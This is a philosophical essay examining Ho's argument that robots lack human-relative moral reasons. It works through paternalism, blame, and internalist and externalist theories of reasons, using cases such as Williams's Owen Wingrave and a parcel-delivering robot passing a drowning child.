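The main case against the equivalence thesis concerns Tom, who is seriously ill, in great pain and determined to end his life. He lives in a society full of robots that will stop him. Ho then imagines that a passer-by called Rachel stops him instead, after failing to talk him out of it. Ho supposes that both interventions are justified but finds Rachel's less awful. She acts out of care, which the robot does not have. Tom can also meaningfully resent her, because he may feel that she did not respect him, whereas resenting a machine with no will is pointless and brings him no relief. Ho concludes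 that, other things equal, paternalism by humans is easier to justify than paternalism by robots.

But the two versions of the case differ in too many ways. The robots are everywhere, and they are stronger and more agile than humans, so Tom has little chance of escaping them. Rachel just happens to pass by, and she talks to him first. People might find the robots worse because Tom cannot escape them, or because nobody has listened to him. A fairer test would compare Rachel with a single robot that happened to pass by and tried to persuade him. People might still find the robot worse, but the difference would probably be smaller.

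The two explanations also support different conclusions. If the robot's intervention leaves Tom with anger he cannot release, that harm is an ordinary reason against intervening. A defender of the equivalence thesis can accept this, since humans also have a reason not to cause lasting frustration, even if they are less likely to cause it. Only the first explanation, that Rachel's care gives her a further reason to act, requires a kind of reason that robots cannot have.

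In *Don't Save Me, Let Me Die!*, a talk on the same theme, Ho argues for the stronger conclusion that it is morally wrong for robots to interfere with people's autonomy. Human-relative reasons alone do not establish this, because lacking one pro tanto reason to intervene weakens a robot's case for intervening, but its other reasons may still be sufficient.

Ho's second argument against the equivalence thesis is about blame. On Scanlon's account, to blame someone is to take their action as impairing one's relationship with them. If a stranger in a mall tells a man arguing with his wife that he should listen to her, the man can fairly reply that it is none of the stranger's business. But if the couple are shouting, they are disrespecting everyone nearby, and the stranger may blame them for that. Ho thinks a robot on an errand may not blame them, because it is not a person and they cannot disrespect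 it. So there is always some reason against using robots to blame people. The robot could presumably still ask for quiet, as a recorded announcement might, without blaming anyone.

### Can both claims be true?

If a robot lacks some reasons because it has no emotions, it might also lack the reason to save a drowning girl. Ho responds to a general version of this worry by separating theories of moral agency from theories about which facts give reasons. Even if something can be a moral agent without having a mind, the mental states of agents that do have minds may still matter morally. Friendship involves loyalty and care, and family relationships involve love, so these attitudes can affect the reasons that friends and relatives have.

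This reply suggests a distinction that Ho does not quite state. A mental fact can be the source of one particular reason without being a precondition of having any reasons. For example, borrowing money gives someone a reason to repay it, but a person who has never borrowed anything still has reasons to do other things. Likewise, Rachel's part in human relationships may give her a reason to help Tom that robots lack, while a child's danger gives a reason to any agent able to save the child. A human stranger at the pond would have both kinds of reason, and a robot would have only the second.

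So the two claims are consistent, but this doesn't show that the robot has a reason to save the girl. A critic could agree that it is the girl's danger that favours the rescue and still insist that her danger is a reason only for agents who can care about it. The capacity to care would then be an enabling condition, like the ability to swim. The comparison with debts can't rule this out, because borrowers and non-borrowers both have minds.

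It is also unclear which mental facts produce human-relative reasons. Charlie has a reason to help Jane even though he shows no sympathy for her, so the reason cannot come from what he feels at the time. It seems to come from his capacity for such feelings, or from his place among people who have them. Yet Ho also says that a disloyal husband who no longer loves his wife may have a weaker reason than her loyal friend to intervene for her good, and here the actual attitude matters. This is plausible for paternalism, because a husband who has stopped caring about his wife seems to have less standing to overrule her. It is much less plausible for rescue, because a father who stopped loving his daughter would hardly have a weaker reason to save her from drowning.

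### Objections to human-relative reasons

Robots may have advantages that make up for the reasons they lack. They may be better at a task than any human, and they can take on risks that no human should. Ho agrees that these advantages sometimes make a robot the better agent to intervene. But he thinks they depend on the situation, like the difference between people who can swim and those who can't, whereas human-relative reasons are available to humans in general. This is not obviously right about risk, because if robots cannot suffer, then in every dangerous situation humans have a reason for caution that robots lack. That would be another general difference, and so another objection to the equivalence thesis, but one that favours using robots.

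People also form close relationships with things that are not persons, such as pets, and someone might feel closer to a household robot than to a stranger. Ho replies that dogs have emotions and can be loyal, so it makes sense to be grateful to them. He adds that treating a robot as a person does not make it one. He says humans stand in relationships with one another by default, whereas robots enter them only if some human chooses. He compares this to adoption, where parent and child have reasons to look after each other only after the adoption. If an owner has agreed to a robot's interference, that interference is no longer paternalism.

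These replies do not fit together well. Ho argued that robots lack human-relative reasons because they have no emotions. But his comparison with adoption implies that an owner's choice can make these reasons available to a robot, which would mean that a robot can have them without emotions. An adopted child has feelings, so the comparison does not explain how a robot could acquire such reasons. Ho would do better to say that the choice may give the *owner* reasons to treat the robot in certain ways but does not change the robot's own reasons.

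Ho rejects the suggestion that people ought to be grateful to robots that improve their lives. He thinks that the gratitude, like the resentment, should go to the people who design or deploy the robot. People can feel grateful to a machine, but Strawson's point concerns when such feelings are appropriate, and they are responses to the quality of someone's will.

A critic might say that robots carry the goodwill of those people, so there is no robot paternalism, only human paternalism carried out through robots. Ho accepts that robots can convey care, but he imagines a father who buys the best care robot available to look after his daughter. However lovingly it behaves, she could reasonably feel that he does not love her enough, because a loving father would spend time with her and try to become a better parent. The example is persuasive about parents because they owe their children their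 company, but it is less persuasive when applied to a town that stations a rescue robot beside a pond. Parents whose child is saved could reasonably take the robot as a sign that the town cares about them, and they wouldn't expect a town official to have been there in person.

Ho also considers whether a behaviourist about moral agency should be a behaviourist about minds. On that view, a robot that behaves exactly like someone with goodwill has goodwill, and so has human-relative reasons too. He calls this view controversial and says that anyone who accepts it should regard moral robots as persons, whereas he assumes in his argument that they are not.

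One could question that assumption without being a behaviourist about minds. In *Two Steps Forward*, Jecker, Atiure and Ajei defend an African relational view of personhood and apply it to the moral standing of social robots. If being a person depends on one's relationships with others, Ho cannot conclude merely from robots' lack of emotions that they are not persons. He would have to show that they cannot stand in the right relationships, and his comparison with adoption makes that harder.

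## What do internalists claim, and would a robot have reasons on their view?

Internalists think that the girl's danger is a reason only for agents who could care about it, but they disagree about what "could care" means. Some think that an agent must already want something that the rescue would serve. Others think it is enough that the agent would want to save her if it thought clearly, or if it were rational. Whether Ho's robot has a reason to save her may depend on which of these views we accept.

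### A family of views

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes internalism as a schema on which every reason for action must bear some relation *R* to some motivational fact *M*, and it leaves *R* and *M* unspecified. *M* might be a fact about what an agent is or can be moved to do, or about her having a certain state of mind, such as a desire, an emotion or an intention. *R* might require this fact to hold now, or only that it would hold under certain conditions. Markovits (2011), in *Internal reasons and the motivating intuition*, gives an example of each. One internalist might say that a person has a reason to act only if she has a relevant desire, while another might require only that she would be moved to act if conditions were suitably ideal.

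The best-known view of the first kind is the Humean theory of reasons. It holds that someone has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve a desire she has, and that this desire is the source of the reason. The theory is named after David Hume, who thought that morality depends on the passions, though scholars dispute whether he held it.

People have reasons they don't know about. If a car is leaking fuel, the driver has a reason to stop even if she hasn't noticed the leak. It would therefore be implausible to require that an agent feel moved by every reason she has. Internalists who focus on motivation instead ask what would move her under better conditions. They have proposed, among other conditions, that she be fully informed, deliberate faultlessly from her present motivations, be practically rational, or be ideally virtuous.

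If internalists choose a loose enough condition, their claim becomes trivial, and an externalist can accept it. For instance, someone who has a reason to apologise would be moved to apologise if she were moved to do everything she has reason to do.

A condition such as full rationality can also change the facts that gave the agent a reason. Gary Watson imagines a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he might smash his racquet into his opponent's face if he crosses the court to shake hands. He has a reason to stay where he is. But if he were fully rational, he wouldn't be so angry and would have no motivation to stay away. Michael Smith's solution is to treat the rational version of the player as an adviser instead of an example to follow. The adviser knows about the actual player's temper and would want him to keep his distance.

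Internalism states only a necessary condition for having a reason, so an agent could have a suitable desire and still lack a reason. Philosophers sometimes also use "internalism" for a separate view, that anyone who *judges* that she has a reason must be motivated to some degree. Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)*, warn that many philosophers use "internal" to mean internal to morality, and so would call a reason based on a prior desire "external".

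### Gin, petrol and Owen Wingrave

The classic defence of internalism is Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979). Williams starts with what he calls the sub-Humean model, on which someone has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve one of their desires. He thinks this model is too simple and improves it in stages.

Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain his action, and he acts rationally given his false belief. But Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol. He concludes that a desire does not give someone a reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would serve the desire. Both conditions apply here, because the man's desire to drink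 what is in the bottle depends on a false belief, and drinking petrol would not satisfy his desire for gin, which does not depend on that belief.

So people can be mistaken about their own reasons. They can also have reasons they are unaware of, because they don't know some fact that would move them if they knew it. Williams adds that the unknown fact must be fairly closely and immediately relevant to what the person is doing. Otherwise, we should say only that the person *would* have a reason if they knew the fact.

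Williams also broadens the model beyond desires in the ordinary sense. An agent's "subjective motivational set", or *S*, as he calls it, can include dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and projects, none of which has to be selfish. Robertson (2019) explains in *Reasons and Practical Possibility* that Williams's "motives" include aims that are moving the agent now, background aims that could move her, and the traits of character and feeling that shape both.

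Deliberation, too, involves more than finding means to ends. Someone with two competing aims may see that she can pursue one and then the other, or she may decide which she cares about more. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would count as one. Imagination can add or remove desires, as when a man who longs to live on a remote island pictures the winters there and stops wanting to go. Williams later summed up his view by saying that a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads to it from motivations he already has. He admits that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, so it is often unclear what a person has reason to do, but he regards this as a merit of the theory.

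The view has uncomfortable consequences. Suppose a man needs medicine but denies any interest in preserving his health. People who tell him he has a reason to take it usually assume that at some level he must want to be well. But if he does not, and his indifference is not due to a false belief and no amount of deliberation would change it, Williams accepts that he has no reason, in the internal sense, to take the medicine. Williams adds that we can seldom know that all of this is true of someone.

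Anyone who still insists that the man has a reason is using the word in what Williams calls the external sense. Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family tells him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Nothing in his *S* would lead him, by deliberation, to enlist, yet his family would still say that he has a reason to, even if this were pointed out to them.

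Williams thinks that claims like the family's are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. The family may mean only that things would be better if Owen enlisted. People can also sensibly call someone cruel, selfish or inconsiderate without claiming that he has a reason to change. But they cannot sensibly suggest that he is irrational to ignore a reason that has no connection with his motivations, a suggestion Williams calls "bluff".

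Owen's case is convenient for Williams because few readers will think that Owen ought to enlist. As Williams notes, an externalist could say that the family is wrong about this particular reason. The example therefore can't show that there are no external reasons, so Williams needs a separate argument for that claim.

### Two readings of Williams's argument

Williams begins with the idea that if something is a reason, someone could act on it, and it would help to explain what they did. The Wingraves' military tradition cannot by itself explain why Owen would enlist, since it is supposed to be a reason for him even when it doesn't motivate him. He would first have to come to believe that it is a reason. Williams grants that this belief could move him, but someone who believes that family honour is a reason for action already has a disposition to act on it, so Owen would then have an internal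 reason.

The externalist must then explain how Owen could come to believe it. Being carried away by his family's rhetoric isn't enough, because the externalist thinks Owen would be getting something right. Owen must therefore reach the belief by deliberating correctly. But deliberation has to start from some motivation, and by hypothesis Owen has none that would lead him to this conclusion. Williams sees no way for the externalist to explain how Owen could reach the belief through correct deliberation without such a motivation.

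Philosophers usually read this as an argument about what can motivate people. In Robertson's reconstruction, it goes roughly as follows:

1. A fact is a reason for someone to do something only if she could do it for that reason.
2. She could do it for that reason only if the reason could motivate her.
3. The reason could motivate her only if she has some motive that doing it would serve.
4. So a fact is a reason for someone to do something only if she has such a motive.

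Premise 1 is the response constraint, which many externalists also accept. Premise 2 is hard to deny. Most externalists who reject the argument object to premise 3, because they think people can recognise a reason through reasoning or insight and act on it, whatever they wanted beforehand.

The argument also seems to work only if "could" means different things in different premises. In one sense, the father who stays on the bank because his daughter's death means nothing to him could act on her danger, because he would do so if he were a decent man. Premise 1 is plausible in this sense, but premise 3 is not, since a decent version of him might have concerns that he now lacks. In a stricter sense, he could act on her danger only if something in his present psychology might lead him to. Premise 3 is then more plausible, but nobody who thinks that the father has a reason to jump in will accept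 premise 1.

Stephen Finlay proposed another reading in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, on which Williams is making a claim about what the word "reason" means. Calling a fact a reason for someone to act means that the fact would explain her acting, or at least being inclined to act, if she were free from ignorance and error and deliberated soundly. Suppose Owen comes to believe that his family's tradition is a reason to enlist. His belief may explain why he enlists. But if nothing in him responds to the tradition itself, the tradition does not explain his enlisting, and his belief is false.

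This version does not depend on the disputed claim that only desires can motivate, because it allows any disposition that helps to explain action. It also fits Williams's text better, since he explicitly grants that beliefs about reasons can motivate people. Its weak point is its definition of a reason. Even if reasons are explanations of some kind, they might explain why it would be *good* to do something, rather than why anyone does it. This alternative seems at least as natural as Williams's. Someone who asks "Why should I help her?" wants to know what counts in favor of helping, and "because she is drowning" is a good answer whether or not it moves the person asking.

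### The parcel robot

Ho does not say whether his mindless robot has desires or goals. If it has no motivational states, then it has no reasons on Williams's view or on the Humean theory, because its deliberation would have no motivation to start from. It would have no reason to save the girl, or even to recharge its own battery. People could still say that it would have been better if the robot had gone in, but Ho could not say that the girl's danger was a reason for the robot to do so.

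However, a robot that runs errands has goals of some sort. Suppose engineers build one only to deliver parcels, and its goal counts as a desire. The robot then has reasons, but all of them derive from that goal. If a bridge is closed, it has a reason to take another road. If a girl is drowning next to the road, the robot may have no reason to stop, and it has some reason not to, since stopping would delay the parcel.

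Williams's correction for false beliefs does not give the robot a reason to act here. The man with the petrol would put the bottle down if he knew what was in it, but the robot may already know everything relevant. It could detect the girl, classify her as a child and correctly predict that she will die.

His broad account of deliberation helps a little more. Saving the girl would serve the robot's goal if she had to sign for the parcel, or if the robot calculated that the town would ban delivery robots after one ignored a drowning child. But these reasons disappear if the parcel is for someone else and nobody is watching. Imagining what the girl was going through might lead a person to care about her, but a robot without feelings could presumably predict every detail of her death without acquiring any new motive.

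Mark Schroeder has defended the Humean theory by arguing that some actions might serve any desire a person could have, in which case everyone would have a reason to do them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that this could produce all the moral reasons people ordinarily recognise. For example, some possible sets of desires would seem to give no reason to keep a promise to someone too weak to retaliate. The parcel robot is an even harder case for Schroeder because it wants only one thing. Most people want many things and need other people's cooperation to get them, so helping others might serve their desires in many ways.

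Unlike a parcel robot, Ho's robot is supposed to behave as well as a good human in everyday life, so its designers have presumably given it something like a goal of keeping people safe. If that goal counts as a desire, a Humean can agree with Ho that the girl's danger is a reason for the robot to save her, but they would disagree about why. If the designers deleted the goal, the Humean would say that the robot no longer had this reason, and Ho would say that it still did.

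It therefore matters to a Humean why the robot does nothing. If the robot has the goal of protecting people but an error in its planning software stops it at the water's edge, even a Humean can say that it failed to do what it had reason to do. If its designers never gave it any goal that a rescue would serve, a Humean has to say that it had no reason to attempt one. Ho doesn't say which kind of robot he has in mind, because on his view it makes no difference.

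### When does a goal count as a desire?

A line of code that directs a machine to reduce the number of undelivered parcels may not count as a desire. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, offers a fairly lenient test, on which a being is an agent if its behaviour is complex enough to need explaining by desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them. He suggests that an innate drive is a primitive desire if it is connected to the creature's perception of its surroundings and its ability to move. He therefore counts infants, kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects as agents.

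Smith's examples are all living creatures, but the parcel robot seems to pass the same test. It tracks its position with cameras, changes its route when a bridge is closed and stops once it has delivered the parcel. A conveyor belt also delivers parcels, but it keeps running when the door at the far end is shut, and we can explain this without mentioning desires. The robot's goal came from engineers rather than evolution, but this does not seem to matter if the goal guides its behaviour in the same way.

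Finlay has argued for a related link between aims and desires. He suggests that behaviour is voluntary only if aiming at it causes it. On one theory of desire, anyone who aims at something must desire either that thing or something it leads to. If the robot aims to deliver parcels, it has a desire on that theory. A sceptic could say that only the robot's owner has this aim and the robot is her tool, like a trolley. That comparison isn't very convincing, because the robot, unlike a trolley, chooses a new route when the road is blocked.

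Other accounts of desire are stricter. Smith himself describes an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake, as partly made up of feelings. On his account, someone with such a desire is disposed both to act to get what she wants and to be pleased when she imagines getting it. Ho's robot can have only the disposition to act, so if both are necessary, it has no intrinsic desires. But this account does not fit easily with Smith's suggestion that insects may have primitive desires, because it is doubtful that an insect is pleased by imagining anything.

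Some philosophers, including Scanlon, think that wanting something, in an important sense, involves seeing something as a reason for it. A robot that cannot understand reasons would have no desires of this kind. A Humean can't make much use of this account, though, because it explains desires in terms of apparent reasons, while the Humean theory explains reasons in terms of desires.

Even if the robot's goal is a desire, it may not be the kind that gives reasons. A familiar example is a man disposed to turn on any radio that is off. Many philosophers think this disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios if he sees nothing good about doing so. The parcel robot looks very similar. A Humean could reply that the man does have a reason, but one so weak that it would be misleading to mention it. To say the same about the robot, she would have to accept that it has some reason to keep delivering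 parcels while the girl drowns, and no reason to stop.

A goal may well explain what a machine does without giving it a reason to do it. Williams's account of deliberation suggests that the machine might also need to be able to revise its goals, although he does not state this as a requirement. People can discover that two of their aims conflict, reconsider them, and lose interest in one after learning what it would involve. A robot that could revise its goals in this way would have something much more like a motivational set than a robot that always maximises a fixed score.

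### Would a rational robot have to be moral?

Kantian internalists think moral reasons do not depend on what an agent happens to want. They agree with Williams that reasons are tied to motivation, or at least to an agent's ends. But they think sound deliberation would lead any rational agent to morality, whatever ends it started with. If they are right, the robot has moral reasons as long as it is a rational agent, whether engineers built it to deliver parcels or to protect people.

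Christine Korsgaard's 1986 paper "Skepticism about Practical Reason" is an influential statement of this view. As Paul Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, she agrees that reasons must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as those people are rational. Rage, grief or illness can stop a person from responding to a reason that still applies to them. Korsgaard points out that this can happen even with simple reasoning about means and ends, and imagines a being who can work out how to get what it wants but is not moved to do it. She replies to Williams that his conclusion follows only if an agent's motivational set contains nothing but ends and desires. The set might also include a capacity to respond to reason itself, which every rational being might have.

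Russell objects that Korsgaard has not explained how reasoning alone can set a body in motion. She compares action with belief, since nobody asks for a special mechanism to explain why a rational person accepts the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell replies that belief does not involve moving anything, and that saying rational people are moved by their reasons only repeats what needs explaining. His objection is less pressing for a machine, because engineers can trace the steps by which a computed result turns on a motor. Tracing them would show how a calculation can lead to movement without showing that the robot is responding to a reason.

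On Korsgaard's view, Ho's robot probably has no reasons. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard observes that people use "reason" both for a faculty, often identified with the active side of the mind, and for conformity to principles, such as the rules of logic. A robot that always behaves well might count as rational in the second sense. But on her account of practical rationality, a rational agent is motivated by general principles that give her a conception of who she is, and Ho's robot could have no such conception because it has no sense of self.

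Smith reaches a similar result with a different argument. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that fully rational agents would all converge on some of the same desires, and that moral reasons depend on those shared desires. Lillehammer objects that people's current desires constrain what they would want after any such process of reflection. Smith has since accepted that his defence of convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider each other's premises and still disagree, one as a utilitarian and the other as a contractualist. We would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them started from credible premises, and the convergence was supposed to establish what is desirable.

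Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Just as a parasite can be better or worse at living off its host, an agent can be better or worse at learning about the world and satisfying its desires. An ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do, even when circumstances change. But its later desires could conflict with its present ones, and other agents could get in its way. Smith thinks the best protection against both is for ideal agents to want everyone to have the capacities agents need, and to want not to interfere when others use them. He concludes that agents have reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever else they want. The girl is about to lose all her capacities, so her danger would be one of these reasons to help.

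Smith's argument is clever but not obviously successful. A world in which everyone had these desires would be a good place to be an agent, but it does not follow that an agent strong enough to dominate everyone else is making a mistake if it lacks them. Smith says that such an agent is open to reasoned criticism, which a Humean would deny. He also admits that his argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons extremely vague.

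Even if the argument works, it doesn't help Ho. Smith thinks that an agent has normative reasons only if it can at least believe that it would be open to criticism for failing, without excuse or justification, to do what it has reason to do. Infants and sharks cannot believe this, so they have desires but no normative reasons. Ho's robot does not understand reasons, so on Smith's view it has no normative reasons either. Smith agrees with Ho that an agent's moral reasons do not depend on what it wants, but he thinks they depend on what it can understand, which Ho denies.

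Markovits, in her book *Moral Reason*, seems at first to offer Ho more. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks that what people have reason to do depends on the ends they already have. But she rejects the claim that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, so she does not rely on either version of Williams's argument. She argues partly that externalists are dogmatic because, when they disagree with someone about what is worthwhile, they can only insist that the person is failing to see the reasons there are. An internalist instead presumes that the person's ends are valuable unless she can find an error in the person's reasoning. The reviewer replies that it is hardly dogmatic to insist that torturing people for fun is wrong.

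Markovits then argues that anyone with ends is committed to valuing humanity. People take their own ends to matter, and she thinks the best explanation is that people themselves matter. Happiness cannot be the explanation, because some people, such as a physicist who sacrifices her well-being for knowledge, pursue ends that make them less happy. If people matter because they set ends for themselves, then everyone who does so matters, including the girl in the pond. The reviewer points out that the argument depends on the premise that everyone's ends matter equally, which a moral sceptic would reject.

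The first step of this argument does not apply to the parcel robot. It has a goal, but it does not think that delivering parcels matters, so nothing commits it to thinking that the girl matters. A more sophisticated robot might set its own ends and value them. But on Markovits's view that robot would itself matter, whereas Ho's robot is supposed to have much lower moral status than a person, if any.

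## Why do externalists think moral reasons hold whatever the agent wants?

On most internalist views, a robot that cares only about delivering parcels has no reason to pull the girl out of the water. Few people would object to this conclusion about a robot. But some of the same theories imply that a father has no reason to save his daughter if he does not care whether she drowns and no amount of clear thinking would make him care. Externalists think the father does have a reason to save her, and Ho needs the same to be true of the robot.

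### Three claims that conflict

The dispute involves three claims, each of them plausible by itself:

1. Someone has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve a desire they have.
2. If an act is morally wrong for someone, they have a reason not to do it.
3. Some acts are morally wrong for anyone, whatever they want.

The first claim is the Humean theory of reasons and the second is moral rationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the third moral absolutism, and uses the example of Hitler ordering genocide to show how the three conflict. Presumably this was wrong even if it served some of his desires and frustrated none of them. If it was wrong, claim 2 implies that he had a reason not to do it. But claim 1 implies that he had such a reason only if refraining would have served one of his desires. Whether genocide was wrong for Hitler would then depend on what he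 wanted, which contradicts claim 3.

This conflict has motivated much of moral philosophy since the 1940s. It arises for any theory that ties reasons to an agent's actual psychology, including Williams's, not only for theories about desires. Korsgaard and Smith avoid it by arguing that every rational agent would be moved in the same way, whatever they started out wanting, but everyone else has to give up one of the claims.

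### Giving up absolutism

Some relativists give up claim 3. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, distinguishes relativism from the trivial point that duties vary with circumstances. If Jack has borrowed ten dollars from George and Mary has not, only Jack has to pay George, but the same demand to pay one's debts applies to both Jack and Mary. Harman's relativist thinks two people can be subject to different moral demands even when no more basic demand on both of them explains the difference.

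The obvious objection to relativism is that if people are bound only by principles they accept, then everyone seems to be subject to a further demand whatever they accept, namely to live by their own principles. Harman considers this objection but still thinks that relativism is coherent and true. He seems to be right that it is coherent. A chess club's rules bind only its members, but this fact is not itself a rule that non-members have to follow.

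Stringer (2011), in *A Defense of Reasons-Internalism*, suggests how Harman gets from internalism to relativism. If a requirement binds someone, it gives her a reason. She has reasons only because of her interests (here, anything in her motivational set). So requirements bind her only because of her interests. If this is right, no moral requirement to save the girl binds the parcel robot. Harman's relativism covers only judgments such as "she ought to have done it" or "it was wrong of her not to do it". A relativist can still say that the girl's death was terrible and that nobody should let such a robot out on the streets.

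Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce, also give up claim 3, but for a different reason. They think moral claims are systematically false because they presuppose external reasons, which do not exist. On this view, it is false that the robot is morally at fault, but it is also false that Hitler was, so the error theory raises no special problem about robots. Joyce thinks people should keep using moral claims as convenient fictions, and an error theorist could include claims about robots in the fiction.

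Both positions are hard to believe, because most people are more confident that genocide is wrong for everyone than they are of any theory of reasons. One alternative is to give up claim 2 instead. Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, published in 1972, argues that an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it. Externalists give up claim 1, which lets them say both that Hitler acted wrongly and that he had reasons not to. The four positions have different implications for a robot that wants only to deliver parcels:

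| Position | Gives up | Did the robot act wrongly? | Did it have a reason to save the girl? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativism | Claim 3 | No | No |
| Error theory | Claim 3 | No, and neither does anyone else | No |
| Foot in 1972 | Claim 2 | Possibly | No |
| Externalism | Claim 1 | Possibly | Possibly |

Ho needs a "yes" in both columns. Externalism allows this but does not guarantee it, because it implies only that the robot's lack of a suitable desire does not rule out a "yes".

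### Do desires create reasons?

Externalists can agree that people who want different things often have different reasons. If one person wants chocolate ice cream and another wants strawberry, they have reasons to buy different flavours. Humeans argue that since some reasons depend on desires, the simplest theory is that they all do. Scanlon and others reply that the enjoyment, rather than the desire, gives each person the reason. Jean Hampton argued instead that people have a basic reason to do what they want, and that this reason does not itself come from a desire. On her account, when someone's desires change, the only difference is in what she has to do to act on that basic reason.

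In *Responses*, Parfit makes a more ambitious argument, about reasons for having desires. If all reasons come from desires, remembering what it was like to be burnt or whipped gives you no reason to *want* to avoid such pain in future. Even if everyone does want to avoid it, we can ask why the awfulness of agony should not count in favour of having that desire, and Parfit thinks his opponents have no good reply.

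Markovits suggests that a desire can be justified by fitting into a coherent set of desires, much as some philosophers think beliefs are justified by fitting together. Parfit objects that beliefs are incoherent when they cannot all be true, and this is not so of desires. Someone may want to save one person's life and to save another person from going blind, but be unable to do both. This does not show that either desire is unjustified. It is also hard to believe that the reason to dread being burnt is that dreading it would make one's desires more coherent.

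The argument is persuasive partly because it concerns self-interest, and people who doubt that morality has any authority over them often find it harder to doubt that they should look after themselves. Thomas Nagel used prudence against internalism for this reason. For example, someone who will visit Israel in six months, and will then regret not knowing any Hebrew, seems to have a reason to study it now, even if she does not yet care about that regret.

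Parfit and Scanlon think the idea of counting in favour is too basic to define. They also hold that truths about reasons are not facts about the natural world that we could confirm by experiment. These truths are more like truths of arithmetic, which mathematicians can accept without worrying about whether numbers exist.

Some internalists hope to explain what it is for a fact to count in favour of an act in the way that scientists explained heat. Scientists discovered that heat is the energy of moving molecules. Markovits proposes that a fact's counting in favour of an act is its showing how the act would fulfil a desire the agent would have after deliberating well. Parfit thinks the comparison fails. "Heat" refers to whatever property melts solids and causes certain sensations, so scientists could find out which property that was. But the property that makes a fact count in favour of an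 act is distinct from its counting in favour, just as the Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine but is not the Moon's shining. An internalist can still say that serving a desire *makes* something a reason, but she then has to argue that nothing else does, and the case of agony is a strong counterexample.

Internalists find external reasons mysterious. If Max has a reason to go to a restaurant because he loves onion rings, his desire explains why the reason is his. An external moral reason is supposed to apply to any agent, so only the fact that Max is an agent could explain why he has it. Korsgaard and others have therefore tried to derive reasons from a rich account of what agency involves. Other externalists explain reasons in terms of value, and could say that anyone able to prevent the girl's death has a reason to do so because her death would be bad.

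Neither explanation clearly extends to the robot. Ho chose a thin conception of agency that ignores the agent's mind, so he cannot derive reasons from Korsgaard's much richer one. The appeal to value is more promising, but he would have to assume that "anyone" includes machines that understand nothing. Parfit's example supports the view that someone can have a reason without a desire that the reason serves, but the person in it remembers being burnt and so knows what agony is like. The example therefore doesn't show that something can have a reason without being able to understand it.

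### The comparison with belief

Another argument for externalism compares action with belief. Suppose a husband has overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair. He may badly want to believe that she is faithful, but that doesn't weaken the evidence. So there are normative reasons for belief that don't depend on desires, and externalists ask why reasons for action should be different. Elijah Millgram adds that experience can reveal both kinds of reason. Someone may discover an unexpected pleasure, and with it a reason to do something that none of her earlier desires supported.

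Internalists can answer that reasons for belief also depend on an aim. As Stringer explains, David Velleman thinks believing something involves regarding it as true with the aim of getting the truth. A detective who assumes the butler is innocent, to see what follows, also treats the claim as true, but she doesn't believe it because her aim is different. If Velleman is right, only beings that aim at truth have beliefs, and so only they have reasons for belief. Velleman concludes that these reasons don't fit neatly into either internalism or externalism, while Stringer thinks they support internalism.

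This answer only partly works. If every believer aims at truth, then the evidence gives every believer reasons, whatever else they want, so reasons for belief are still very unlike reasons to buy strawberry ice cream. An externalist could hope that moral reasons likewise apply to anyone who acts, whatever they want. The internalist therefore needs to show that action differs from belief. One suggestion is that belief by its nature aims at truth, while action aims at satisfying some desire of the agent. That would explain why only reasons for action vary with desires, but an externalist has little reason to accept this account of action, since it comes close to assuming internalism.

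The comparison may help Ho in one respect. Velleman allows that the aim of truth may be built into someone's cognitive mechanisms without her choosing it or being aware of it. The parcel robot seems to have a simple version of this aim, since its software corrects its map when its cameras show that a bridge is closed. So the image of a child in the water may be a reason for the robot to conclude that a child is there, even though it does not understand what a reason is. But this reason would come from an aim the robot already has. The robot has no built-in aim that a rescue would serve, so the comparison gives it no reason to help the child.

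### The argument from blame

Externalists also appeal to blame. Suppose the father lets his daughter drown because he would rather stay dry. People would blame him, and Nagel and Smith think that blaming someone involves judging that he had a reason to act differently. The argument is then:

1. Some acts are wrong whatever the agent wants.
2. If an agent acts wrongly, blame is warranted.
3. Blame is warranted only if the agent had a reason not to act as he did.
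4. So some reasons do not depend on what the agent wants.

The third premise is open to doubt. People do not usually blame someone for ignoring reasons outside morality. If a man wastes his savings on lottery tickets, they may pity or scorn him. So blame seems to require something besides a failure to respond to reasons, and that further condition might be enough by itself. One suggestion, drawing on Nomy Arpaly's work, is that an act is blameworthy if it comes from a character that lacks certain concerns. The father would then be blameworthy because he does not care about his daughter, whether or not he has a reason to save her. Trees and tigers would not be, because they have no character in this sense.

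Williams accepts the third premise but thinks blame can create the reason it presupposes. Most people want others to respect them, so the prospect of blame gives them an internal reason to behave well. Many philosophers reply that blame is appropriate only if the person deserves it, regardless of how it affects their behaviour.

Russ Shafer-Landau finds material in Williams's work for an argument in the opposite direction. It is fair to blame someone only if he could have acted differently, and what he can do depends partly on his desires. If blame also requires that he ignored a reason, then his desires must limit his reasons too. Externalists reply that the father could have acted differently in the sense that matters, since he can swim and nobody held him back. They see no reason to accept a stricter sense of "could" on which his indifference excuses him.

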